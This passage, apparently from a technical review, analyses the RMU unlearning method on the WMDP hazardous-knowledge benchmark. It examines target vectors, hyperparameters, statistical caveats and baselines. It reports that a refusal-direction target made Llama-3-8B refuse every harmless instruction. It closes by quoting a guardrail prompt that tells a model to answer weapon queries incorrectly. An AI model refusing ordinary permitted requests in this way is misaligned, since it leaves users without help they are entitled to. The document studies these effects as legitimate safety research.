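The angle is 30 degrees and barely changes from draw to draw. With 4,096 entries, the standard deviation of its cosine is about 0.0025.

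It follows that $\mathbf{u}$ has a fixed part and a random part:

$$\mathbf{u} \approx 0.87\,\mathbf{e} + 0.5\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{e}$ that differs in every run. The direction $\mathbf{e}$ is the same in every run, and it accounts for about three quarters of the squared length of $\mathbf{u}$ (0.87² ≈ 0.75). For Zephyr, with $c$ = 6.5, the target is about 5.6 units along $\mathbf{e}$ plus 3.25 units along $\mathbf{r}$. The random parts of two draws of $\mathbf{u}$ are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of the 0.75 cosine between the draws comes from the fixed part.

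If the entries were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the vector would have no such fixed part. With 4,096 entries, its cosine with any fixed direction would typically be within about 0.016 of zero.

Repeating RMU with new draws of $\mathbf{u}$ is therefore a poor test of whether direction matters, because every draw is about 30 degrees from $\mathbf{e}$. A better test needs targets that point well away from $\mathbf{e}$.

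### Targets drawn from a Gaussian

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* defines such a variant, called Random Steering Vector. It replaces RMU's target $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ with the frozen model's hidden state plus $c\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a unit vector with a Gaussian direction. This is CUT's formula with noise in place of the novice direction. The variant differs from RMU in both the distribution of directions and whether the target keeps the original hidden state, so either could explain a difference in scores.

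The same paper offers a theoretical reason why noise should be enough. Let $z$ be the hidden state of a hazardous passage, $v$ the vector that unlearning adds to it, and $\ell$ the model's loss in producing the right continuation. For small $v$, averaging over possible draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z+v)] \approx \ell(z) + \mathbb{E}[v]^\top \nabla \ell(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right]$$

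where $\nabla\ell$ is the slope of the loss and the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. If $v$ is Gaussian and centred on zero, the middle term vanishes. If the loss also curves upward in every direction around $z$, the last term is positive. Noise then makes the correct continuation less likely on average, whichever way the noise points.

This argument fits Random Steering Vector better than RMU. The average of RMU's $\mathbf{u}$ is about 0.87 $\mathbf{e}$, not zero, so the middle term remains and could raise or lower the loss. The approximation also holds only for small shifts, and RMU's shift is not small. Finally, a training run uses one fixed draw, so a result about the average over draws may not hold for a particular run.

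*Beyond Forgetting*, from January 2026, includes experiments in which the target is the frozen hidden state plus a scaled random vector. On Zephyr-7B, a fixed random vector reduced the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores from 54.4% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. This is good evidence that unlearning doesn't need a meaningful direction.

The direction does have to stay the same throughout training. When the trainer drew a new random vector at every update, WMDP accuracy barely moved, ending at 53.1%. The paper attributes this to updates that push in conflicting directions and undo each other. The squared-distance loss gives a simple way to see it. If the added vector $v_i$ varies from step to step around an average $\bar{v}$, and $f$ is the frozen hidden state, then

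$$\mathbb{E}_i\|h - (f + c\,v_i)\|_2^2 = \|h - (f + c\,\bar{v})\|_2^2 + \text{a constant}$$

Training therefore moves the hidden states toward the average target. If the draws point equally in all directions, $\bar{v}$ is zero and the average target is the original hidden state. This is consistent with the measured cosine of 0.98 between the hidden states before and after training with resampling.

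CUT also changed its vector at every update and still worked. It chose from a small set of novice-minus-expert differences, which probably had much in common and so would not have averaged to zero. By the same reasoning, resampling RMU's $\mathbf{u}$ at every step should shorten the effective target by only about 13%, because the component along $\mathbf{e}$ does not average out.

### Length and direction are hard to separate

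With the fixed random vector, the cosine between the hidden states before and after training was 0.11, so they were almost at right angles. Adding a long vector to a hidden state lengthens and turns it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original state, a cosine of 0.11 implies that the added vector is about nine times as long as the original state.

This helps explain why almost any long vector would work. Zephyr, like most current language models, rescales each hidden state to a standard length before each attention part and each MLP. If nine tenths of the hidden state is an added vector, the original content shrinks to about a ninth of its former size after rescaling, so the later layers receive much less of it. *Beyond Forgetting* describes this as flooding the model's internal signal with noise.

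The rescaling also suggests a limit on Li and colleagues' explanation. If training made a hidden state nine times longer without changing its direction, rescaling would remove most of the difference before the next layer used it, although the corrections that later layers add would still be small by comparison. Lengthening a state would therefore probably do less damage if its direction stayed the same. Their claim is easiest to defend if it means that the choice of new direction doesn't matter much, which is also what a random target tests.

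### Targets that stand for a concept

If almost any direction produces forgetting, a developer can choose one for its other effects. *Beyond Forgetting* tests this with directions for concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. To find a concept's direction, the researchers collected two sets of prompts that differed in that concept, for example true and untrue answers to the same questions. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at the loss layer to tell the two sets apart, and rescaled its weights to length one. They then scaled this vector and added it to the frozen model's hidden state to get the target for hazardous text.

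In the table, "behaviour" for the first two models means accuracy on the single-answer multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For Llama-3-8B, it means the share of harmless instructions the model refused. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Target | WMDP | MMLU | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None (original model) | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
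| | Random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| | Truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None (original model) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| | Random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| | Truthfulness | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| | Random | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| | Refusal | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The choice of target vector hardly affects WMDP and MMLU scores, which supports Li and colleagues, but it greatly affects the behaviour scores. With the refusal target, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, although the researchers detected refusals crudely, by searching for stock phrases.

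The concept vector alone did not cause the forgetting. When the researchers added it to the hidden states of a model that had not been trained to unlearn, the model's behaviour changed, but its WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or both fell. An added vector shifts the hidden states the same way for all text, whereas training with a retain loss makes the shift depend on the text.

That dependence is evidently loose. The behaviour also changed on harmless instructions and trivia questions, so some of the shift must reach ordinary prompts. The retain set was Wikitext, which contains few instructions. MMLU fell by only 1.3 points in the model that refused everything, so a good MMLU score does not rule out a large change of this kind. A random target may affect ordinary prompts just as widely, but in ways that are harder to notice.

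Random targets had side effects too. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, a model trained with a random target answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews. A target for naming capitals raised Zephyr's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0%, but a target for the past tense reduced its accuracy at naming capitals to 2.1%. The paper's claim that unrelated tasks were unaffected overstates its results.

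The target's direction seems to affect forgetting in one case, Qwen2.5-7B. A random target reduced the model's WMDP accuracy from 64.4% to 58.8%, while a target derived from worked mathematics examples reduced it to 41.6%. But MMLU accuracy fell by 13.1 points with the mathematics target, compared with 2.8 with the random one. In both cases, WMDP accuracy fell by roughly two points for each point lost on MMLU, so the mathematics target may just have disturbed the model more.

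The evidence therefore favours a narrower version of Li and colleagues' claim. For the 7-billion-parameter models closest to theirs, the choice of direction has little effect on WMDP and MMLU scores as long as the trainer keeps it fixed and the shift is long enough. The direction can still greatly affect how the model behaves outside those benchmarks.

*Beyond Forgetting* proves that a random vector is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to any given concept vector. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the absolute value of the cosine is at most 0.05 with a probability of at least 98.8%. The proof does not cover RMU's target $\mathbf{u}$, because it assumes that the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and $\mathbf{u}$ is not. If some concept had a cosine of 0.2 with the direction whose entries are all equal, every $\mathbf{u}$ drawn by the published recipe would have a cosine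 of about 0.17 with that concept, and models trained with RMU would tend to share any resulting side effect.

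## Choosing the layer, the steering coefficient and the retain weight

With a random target, the trainer still has three main numbers to set: the loss layer ℓ, the steering coefficient $c$ and the retain weight $\alpha$. Li and colleagues chose them by search, which means training the same model many times under different settings and comparing the results. They settled on these values:

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
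|---|---|---|---|
| Loss layer ℓ | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steering coefficient $c$ | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Retain weight $\alpha$ | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |

Li et al. searched for the layer ℓ between the third layer and the last. The third is the earliest possible choice because RMU also updates the two layers before ℓ. They tried training for 150, 300 and 500 updates, but don't say which they used for which model. Yi-34B would probably have forgotten little after 150 updates, since the norm of its hidden states on hazardous text rose sharply only after about 200. They also tuned the retain weight $\alpha$ but don't give the range they tried. For the steering coefficient $c$, they give only the final values.

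Each candidate setting needs its own training run and benchmark evaluation. If Li and colleagues combined every layer of Zephyr-7B with every training length, they needed about 90 runs before varying $c$ or $\alpha$.

### The loss layer

The chosen layers all lie about a quarter of the way up each model. If layers are numbered from zero, as in the released Zephyr model, layer 7 is the eighth of 32 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 is the sixteenth of 60 in Yi-34B.

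Li and colleagues preferred early layers because their experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing hidden states with larger norms there. Using an early layer also takes less computation, because the trainer can stop each pass through the model at that layer. Their account of the search does not include scores for each layer, so readers cannot see how much worse the other layers were.

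Dang and colleagues (AAAI 2025) varied ℓ from layer 3 to layer 31 on Zephyr-7B, keeping $c$ at 6.5 and $\alpha$ at 1,200. RMU reduced WMDP accuracy at layers 3 to 10 and had little effect at layers 11 to 31.

They also tracked the norm of the hidden states on hazardous text. At the early layers, the norm started below 6.5 and rose quickly toward that value during training. At the middle and later layers, it started above 6.5 and stayed where it was, and the forget loss did not converge.

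A small calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests why. Suppose a hidden state starts at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ and training adds all of $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ to it, with $c$ = 6.5. The starting lengths of 3 and 30 below are illustrative, not measured.

| | Hidden state of length 3 | Hidden state of length 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget loss before | 51 | 942 |
| Forget loss after adding $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ | 9 | 900 |
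| New length | 7.2 | 30.7 |
| Angle between old and new state | 65° | 12° |

The long hidden state receives the same push as the short one, but its length hardly changes and it turns by only 12 degrees. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, so the rescaled input is nearly the same as it was without the push. To lower the loss much further, training would have to cancel the original hidden state, which differs from token to token, so a single added vector cannot cancel it. The example slightly understates what one vector can do, because the hidden states at a given layer usually share some component, which one vector could cancel.

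If this is right, the method fails at later layers at least partly because $c$ is too small there. A target of length 6.5 is long relative to the activations at layer 7 but short relative to those at layer 20, so an experiment that keeps $c$ at 6.5 for every layer can't show that later layers are unsuitable in themselves.

Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original hidden state's length, which gives a fairer test of the effect of depth. With a multiple of five, accuracy on the biology questions was 15.6 points lower on average than with the original method at layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr-7B. So a longer target makes unlearning work at many of the later layers.

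This variant doesn't make unlearning work at every layer. When Dang and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B, biology accuracy fell from 67.3% to below 38% at every layer from 3 to 17, but stayed at 52% or higher at every layer from 22 on. Depth seems to matter even when the target is long enough. This may be because hidden states near the top of a model have more to do with the next token than with the subject of the text, which would make hazardous and ordinary passages harder to tell apart.

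Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly noise affects different layers. They added a fixed noise vector to the average hidden state on hazardous text and computed the squared change in a later layer's output as a fraction of that output's squared length. In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the fraction was smaller for deeper layers, which agrees with Li and colleagues' preference for early layers. However, hidden states tend to lengthen with depth, so dividing by squared length would by itself produce some of the decline, and the whole decline may only reflect that growth.

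### The steering coefficient

A suitable value of $c$ depends on the norm of the model's hidden states. If every hidden state had ten times the norm, the target would also need ten times the norm to turn them by the same angle. Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works when $c$ is larger than the norm of the hidden states on hazardous text at the chosen layer.

They also varied $c$ on Zephyr-7B. WMDP accuracy fell further as $c$ rose, but MMLU accuracy dropped significantly at large values.

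In the same study, they measured the cosine between $\mathbf{u}$ and the hidden states of hazardous passages at layer 7. The cosines rose with $c$, and at the largest values most of them were close to 1, so the hidden states pointed almost exactly along the target. The geometry makes this unsurprising. If training adds $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ to an original state $f$ at right angles to it, the cosine is

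$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, f + c\,\mathbf{u}) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + \|f\|_2^2}}$$

For an original state of length 3, this gives 0.71 at $c$ = 3, 0.91 at $c$ = 6.5 and 0.995 at $c$ = 30.

Dang and colleagues offer a more elaborate derivation. They approximate the later layers by a linear map $J$ and look for the $c$ that makes the output for the target as close as possible to the output for the average original hidden state. Leaving out a small error term, the answer is

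$$c = \frac{\|J f\|_2}{\|J\mathbf{u}\|_2}\,\cos(J\mathbf{u}, J f)$$

They read this as showing that alignment increases with $c$. The argument is hard to accept as it stands. It relies on choosing the value of $c$ for which the later layers' response to the target is closest to their response to the original state, but forgetting requires the responses to differ. The cosine on the right also describes the original state, which doesn't depend on $c$. The measured cosines are much better evidence that alignment increases with $c$.

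They also suggest that a larger $c$ could make the model's logits more random, because the variance of $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ grows with $c^2$. But that variance is across possible draws of $\mathbf{u}$, and a trained model has only one draw, so a large variance doesn't by itself make its answers less predictable.

### Why 6.5 for one model and 300 for another

Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and RMU used layer 7 in both. Li and colleagues do not explain why $c$ is 46 times as large for Mixtral.

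The obvious explanation is that Mixtral's hidden states have much larger norms at that layer. Comparing the average norms on hazardous text would test this in a few minutes of computing, but neither Li and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues report the comparison. One model card suggests that $c$ has no natural relation to model size. The card, an individual's *gemma 2 2b it rmu golf*, lists a coefficient of 1,000 at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, a model far smaller than Zephyr-7B. This is weak evidence, since nobody has reviewed the card and the search for a coefficient may have ended at an odd value.

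The values may also come from CUT. Li and colleagues say that RMU steers toward random vectors with the same norm as the vectors CUT steered toward. CUT multiplied the difference between two hidden states by a coefficient, which was 50 for Zephyr-7B. If the product had a norm of about 6.5, the difference had a norm of about 0.13, and RMU's 6.5 would be a measured norm carried over from CUT. This explanation is less convincing for Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B, because a measured norm is unlikely to be exactly 300 for both models, and Yi-34B's hidden states have 7,168 dimensions. That value looks more like a round number someone tried and kept.

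The exact value may also matter little once $c$ is large. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 30 to an original state of length 3 turns it by 84 degrees, and adding one of length 300 turns it by more than 89. Later layers rescale their inputs, so the rescaled inputs would be nearly the same in both cases, and WMDP scores might be about equal over a wide range of $c$. Mixtral might then tolerate 300 because it separates hazardous from ordinary text more cleanly than Zephyr does, so that steering affects ordinary text less. This is only a guess.

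Mixtral also differs in having eight MLPs per layer, called experts, and it sends each token through two of them. Each expert therefore handles about a quarter of the tokens on average and gets less training from each batch, which a more distant target might compensate for. Training stops after at most 500 updates, so the hidden states need not reach a length of 300. With such a distant target, $c$ may mainly set how strongly the loss pulls on the hidden states.

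The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A developer can't copy $c$ from one model to another, even when the two have the same dimensions, so they should at least measure the hidden states first.

### Why the retain weight can be so large

The retain weight $\alpha$ is easier to compare across models than the steering coefficient $c$, because both terms of the loss are squared distances and $\alpha$ therefore has no units. Scaling all the hidden states and $c$ by the same factor would not change the best $\alpha$. The three published values of $\alpha$ differ by less than a factor of five.

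They all look far too large at first. Suppose training had to shift the hidden states of hazardous and ordinary text by the same vector $\delta$. With $f$ as the original hidden state of a hazardous token, the loss would be

$$\|f + \delta - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$(f + \delta - c\,\mathbf{u}) + \alpha\,\delta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} - f}{1 + \alpha}$$

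The best shift covers a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the distance to the target, which is 0.083% at $\alpha$ = 1,200. A hidden state that started 6.9 units from its target would move less than 0.006 units, so the model would forget almost nothing.

RMU works because the two shifts need not be equal. Suppose ordinary text shifts by a fraction $\rho$ of the hazardous shift, so that $\rho$ measures how much of the push leaks. The retain term becomes $\alpha\rho^2\|\delta\|_2^2$, and the same steps give

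$$\delta = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} - f}{1 + \alpha\rho^2}$$

If nothing leaks, $\rho$ is zero and the shift covers the whole distance, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The table shows how little leakage each published $\alpha$ allows if the hazardous text is to move half or nine tenths of the way.

| | $\alpha$ | Distance covered if both texts shift equally | Leak that allows half the distance | Leak that allows nine tenths |
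|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1,200 | 0.083% | 2.9% | 0.96% |
| Yi-34B | 350 | 0.28% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,600 | 0.062% | 2.5% | 0.83% |

The leak can be uneven, because the loss averages squared distances over tokens and a few large shifts can add as much to it as many small ones. If Zephyr-7B shifted one ordinary token in every 1,200 as far as a hazardous one and left the rest unchanged, $\alpha\rho^2$ would equal 1 and the activations on hazardous text would move only halfway to their target.

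With a large $\alpha$, moving the activations on hazardous text lowers the total loss only if the model can distinguish that text well from the retain text, but $\alpha$ doesn't limit how far those activations can move.

The formula also explains the MMLU losses that Dang and colleagues saw at large $c$. Raising $c$ increases the distance to the target without changing the fraction of it that the hidden states cover. Suppose the leak is 1%, the hidden states start with length 3, and $\alpha$ = 1,200, so that hazardous text moves 89% of the way. Ordinary text then moves by about 0.06 (2% of its length) at $c$ = 6.5 and by about 0.58 (19%) at $c$ = 65. A developer who raises $c$ therefore has to separate the two kinds of text better or accept more damage.

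### Too small and too large

With $\alpha$ at zero, nothing in the loss would stop training from moving the activations of every text to the target, so the model would lose its general abilities along with the hazardous ones. At $\alpha$ = 1, even if training shifted the hazardous and retain texts equally, it would move them half the distance to the target. A very large $\alpha$ would penalize even tiny changes to the retain text so heavily that the hazardous text would stay near its starting point. MMLU accuracy would stay high, but WMDP accuracy would barely change.

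A range of $\alpha$ between these extremes works, but its width is unclear because Li and colleagues did not publish scores for the values they rejected, and Dang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1,200 throughout. Of the three final models, Yi-34B had the smallest $\alpha$ and lost two points on MMLU, while the others lost about one. This is only weak evidence about the effect of $\alpha$, since the models differ in many other ways.

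Dang and colleagues tested the reasoning about leakage by training Zephyr-7B with their adaptive variant and $\alpha$ = 1,200, but with the subject-specific retain sets in place of Wikitext. These sets contain general biology papers and ordinary computing text. The table gives percent accuracy for the original model and for some of the loss layers.

| Loss layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
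|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |
| 11 | 62.0 | 41.3 | 57.1 |

At most layers the model forgot almost nothing about biology, and from layer 12 on neither subject's score changed by more than about two points. The formula predicts this when the two kinds of text are hard to tell apart, because the leak is then large and the retain weight keeps the model nearly unchanged.

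At layers 6 and 10, by contrast, accuracy fell nearly to chance on biology, cybersecurity and MMLU, so the model seems to have lost most of its knowledge in every subject. The formula doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the retain set represents all ordinary text. A large $\alpha$ protects only text that resembles the retain set, which here covered only biology and computing. Plausibly, training found a shift that spared the biology papers and the code but damaged the rest of the model's knowledge, including law, history and the other subjects that MMLU tests.

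To explain the failures, Dang and colleagues measured how much vocabulary the forget and retain sets share. Averaged over pairs of documents, 20.8% of single tokens and 5.5% of two-token sequences in the biology retain set also occur in the forget set. For cybersecurity the figures are 27.5% and 12.3%. They call this a high degree of overlap, but they give no figures for Wikitext, and any two English texts will share many common words. The word counts therefore support the conclusion less well than the experiment does.

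### Settings chosen on the test itself

Li and colleagues chose settings by WMDP and MMLU accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same two benchmarks. They don't mention setting aside separate questions for this choice in describing the search. The best score from many runs on a test is partly the result of luck, so it will usually be a bit too high.

A rough upper limit on this selection effect comes from assuming that 90 settings are equally good and that their scores differ only by independent chance. On 1,273 biology questions, a model that scores around 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lowest of the 90 scores would be expected to fall about 2.5 standard errors, or three points, below the true figure. The real effect is probably smaller, since every run uses the same questions and much of the chance variation is shared. RMU lowered biology accuracy by more than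 30 points on Zephyr-7B, so selection can't explain the drop, though it could explain why one setting scores 28% and another 31%.

The private biology questions also provide a partial check on the effect of tuning on the public questions. After unlearning, the models scored about the same on both sets. With 122 private questions, the standard error is about four points, which is small enough to rule out a large effect but not one of three points.

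Randomness in training may affect the results more than the choice of questions does. When Dang and colleagues ran their adaptive variant on Yi-6B, a smaller relative of Yi-34B, biology accuracy was 26.1% with layer 7 and 26.2% with layer 9, but 63.3% with layer 8, almost unchanged from the original 64.8%. There is no obvious reason for layer 8 to differ. They report one figure per layer, so we can't tell whether a second run with a new random vector would also fail at layer 8. If results can vary this much between runs, a search that trains once per setting may discard good layers and will tend to keep lucky ones.

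A search also needs a rule for weighing forgetting against damage, and Li and colleagues don't state theirs. The choice of rule can matter a lot. In Dang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, layer 8 gave the lowest biology accuracy, 24.5%, but MMLU fell from 58.7% to 47.3%. Layer 5 gave 27.6% on biology and 54.9% on MMLU. A developer who looked only at WMDP would pick layer 8 and lose 7.6 more points on MMLU than at layer 5, while lowering biology accuracy by only 3.1 more points, which is about the size of the noise.

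The Gemma model card reports results on both the training questions and test questions held out from tuning. It combines a score for forgetting and a score for sparing other knowledge into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. The combined score was 0.90 on the training questions and 0.77 on the test questions. Most of the drop came from the score for sparing other knowledge, which fell from 0.88 to 0.68, while the forgetting score fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. This was one small model trained to forget a sport, so it is weak evidence about Zephyr-7B. But it suggests that tuning may overstate how well a method spares other knowledge more than how well it forgets, because side effects that nobody measured during the search can grow.

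The search supports the comparison between RMU and older methods reasonably well, because Li and colleagues also tuned the older methods. For LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with training toward random answers, they tried 36 combinations of four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights on forgetting. For SSD, which weakens the model weights that matter most for the forget set, they tried another 36. For SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from a frozen copy on the forget set and match it elsewhere, they tried 18 main combinations. Picking the best combination would make each of these methods look somewhat better than it is.

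Li and colleagues also plotted the results of a whole search on Zephyr-7B, which is more informative than comparing only the best runs because it shows how each method does when its settings are not ideal. Their method reduced WMDP accuracy the most for a given MMLU accuracy, but the plot dates from the first release, so it shows CUT and the older set of questions. They also had to adapt SCRUB and SSD from image classification, and they note that SCRUB is known to do poorly when the trainer lacks most of the relevant data. A specialist in either method might have got better results from it.

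This kind of search cannot choose between settings that give the same accuracy. Two models that both get 28% on the biology questions may still differ in how they answer open questions or in how easily an attacker can restore the missing knowledge.

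## Accuracy on hazardous and general questions, before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU with the settings from their search and tested each model before and after on WMDP, MMLU and MT-Bench. WMDP and MMLU scores are percent correct, and MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
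| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| GPT-4, for reference | 82.2 | 55.3 | 83.4 | 9.13 |

Li and colleagues chose the three models, all from 2023, as some of the strongest open models of their sizes. They included GPT-4, also from 2023, as an upper bound. They published the scores in 2024 at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

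### The share of above-chance accuracy removed

Cybersecurity scores fell about half as far as biology scores, but they had less far to fall. Zephyr-7B started only 19 points above the 25% that guessing would give it on cybersecurity, and even GPT-4 managed only 55.3%. A fairer comparison divides the fall by the distance from the starting score to chance:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - 25}$$

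For Zephyr-7B on biology this is (63.7 − 31.2)/(63.7 − 25) = 32.5/38.7, or 84%. On MMLU it is 1.0/33.1, or 3%.

| Share of above-chance accuracy removed | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| MMLU | 3% | 4% | 3% |

By this measure, RMU did about as well on cybersecurity as on biology. The standard errors on the WMDP shares are roughly three to five percentage points, so most of the differences between models and subjects could be due to chance.

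The share has a simple interpretation if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With $k$ as the fraction of questions it knows and $a$ as its accuracy,

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Zephyr-7B would then have known 52% of the biology answers before RMU and 8% after. Yi-34B would have gone from 67% to 8%, and Mixtral-8x7B from 66% to 12%. These figures are only a guide, because real models also have partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one option. They still show that Yi-34B started with much more biology knowledge than Zephyr-7B, and that RMU left both at about the same level.

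The MMLU losses are small but probably real. If every question counts equally, one point is about 140 of the 14,079 test questions. A single score near 58% has a standard error of 0.4 points, and comparing two versions of a model on the same questions is usually more precise than comparing them on separate samples. Scores also fell for all three models. Part of the loss comes from virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what RMU removed.

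The MT-Bench averages are harder to interpret. Zephyr-7B's average fell by 0.23, which is about 37 points in total over the test's 160 replies. That loss could come from 37 replies that each scored one point lower, or from about five that dropped from 9 to 1. A user would notice the five bad replies much more, particularly if they came on questions that only sounded like the forget set.

### How near to chance the scores came

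Li and colleagues describe the WMDP scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B after RMU as near random, but they don't claim this for Mixtral-8x7B. The standard error of accuracy from pure guessing on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$, or 1.21 points for the biology questions and 0.97 points for the cybersecurity questions. The table gives each model's distance from 25% after RMU, in points and in standard errors.

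| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6.2 points (5.1) | 5.7 points (4.7) | 9.0 points (7.4) |
| Cybersecurity | 3.2 points (3.3) | 4.0 points (4.1) | 5.8 points (6.0) |

None of the six scores is consistent with pure guessing. The closest is Zephyr-7B's 28.2% on cybersecurity, which a guesser would match or beat about once in 2,000 attempts. On biology, Zephyr-7B answered about 397 questions correctly and Mixtral-8x7B about 433, compared with 318 expected from guessing. Li and colleagues chose their settings using these same questions, so the true gaps above chance are probably a little larger.

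"Near random" fairly describes how far the scores fell, but they remained above chance, and the reason is less clear. RMU may have failed to remove some of the knowledge. *SHRED* also points to questions that depend on knowledge from outside the forget corpora, a problem it found to be much worse for cybersecurity. If that were the main reason, cybersecurity scores should have stayed further above chance than biology scores, but they ended fewer points above chance in all three models. RMU did remove a slightly smaller share of above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity than in biology in all three, but the differences could be noise.

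A model may also get some answers right without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a study of a different unlearning technique, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, answered each question with its options in all 24 possible orders. It got 172 questions right in every order, and it still got 39 of those right in every order when the prompt left out the question itself. With a looser requirement of 20 orders out of 24, the number rose to 72.

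A test-taker who knew no biology and always picked the longest option would therefore score 42%, well above any of the unlearned models. To match the unlearned Zephyr-7B's 31.2%, it would only need to pick the longest option on about 36% of questions and guess on the rest (25 + 0.36 × 17 ≈ 31.1). The excess over 25% could therefore reflect no knowledge of biology. The same cues presumably helped the original models too, in which case part of Zephyr-7B's 32.5-point drop came from losing test-taking skill. Knowing which options the unlearned models picked would help to tell these explanations apart, but Li and colleagues do not report this.

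### Three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B

Li and colleagues also ran LLMU, SCRUB and SSD on Zephyr-7B.

| | Original model | RMU | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 59.5 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 35.0 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 5.48 |

LLMU removed 11% of the model's above-chance accuracy on biology and 40% on MMLU, so it harmed general knowledge more than the knowledge it targeted. SSD did the same, removing 35% on biology and 53% on MMLU. SCRUB was more selective, removing 51% on biology and 21% on MMLU, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench grade of 1.43. The gaps between biology and MMLU are far too large to be sampling error.

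These results could reflect the methods or the way Li and colleagues ran them. They tried quite a few combinations, as the previous section showed, but they had to adapt each method.

LLMU originally stops training once the loss on the unwanted text reaches a set maximum, but Li and colleagues trained for a fixed 500, 750 or 1,000 steps. LLMU relies on gradient ascent, whose loss has no upper limit, so dropping the stopping rule may have contributed to the collapse in the MT-Bench score. Li and colleagues also cut every passage to 200 characters, about 30 words, and used two passages per batch. Even the longest run therefore used at most 400,000 characters of hazardous text, and the first 200 characters of a scientific paper may contain little more than its title and first sentence.

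SCRUB and SSD come from image classification. For SCRUB, Li and colleagues used Wikitext for the part of the loss that preserves ordinary ability. They ran 600 steps and included forgetting steps only in the first 300, as SCRUB's inventors recommend. They also tried a shorter schedule at the highest learning rate.

For SSD, they replaced the loss with one for predicting text and explored settings by hand to find sensible ranges before the search.

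The three methods did poorly on Zephyr-7B, so Li and colleagues did not run them on the two larger models, and the comparison comes from that one seven-billion-parameter model. Their plot of the whole search shows CUT instead of RMU, so it can't be used to check whether RMU's lead depends on picking each method's best run. The table is good evidence that RMU beat these three methods as Li and colleagues adapted them, but it doesn't cover newer methods designed for language models.

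### Telling the model to withhold the answer

In March 2024, the month WMDP came out, a group of researchers objected that unlearning papers were leaving out the most obvious comparison: guardrails, such as an instruction in front of every question or a filter between the user and the model. Guardrails leave the weights unchanged, and the group argued that they could do about as well as fine-tuning on the usual tests. The group also argued that anyone proposing a compute-intensive method should check it against guardrails.

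For WMDP they tried three guardrails on Zephyr-7B:

- **An instruction.** They put one sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly."
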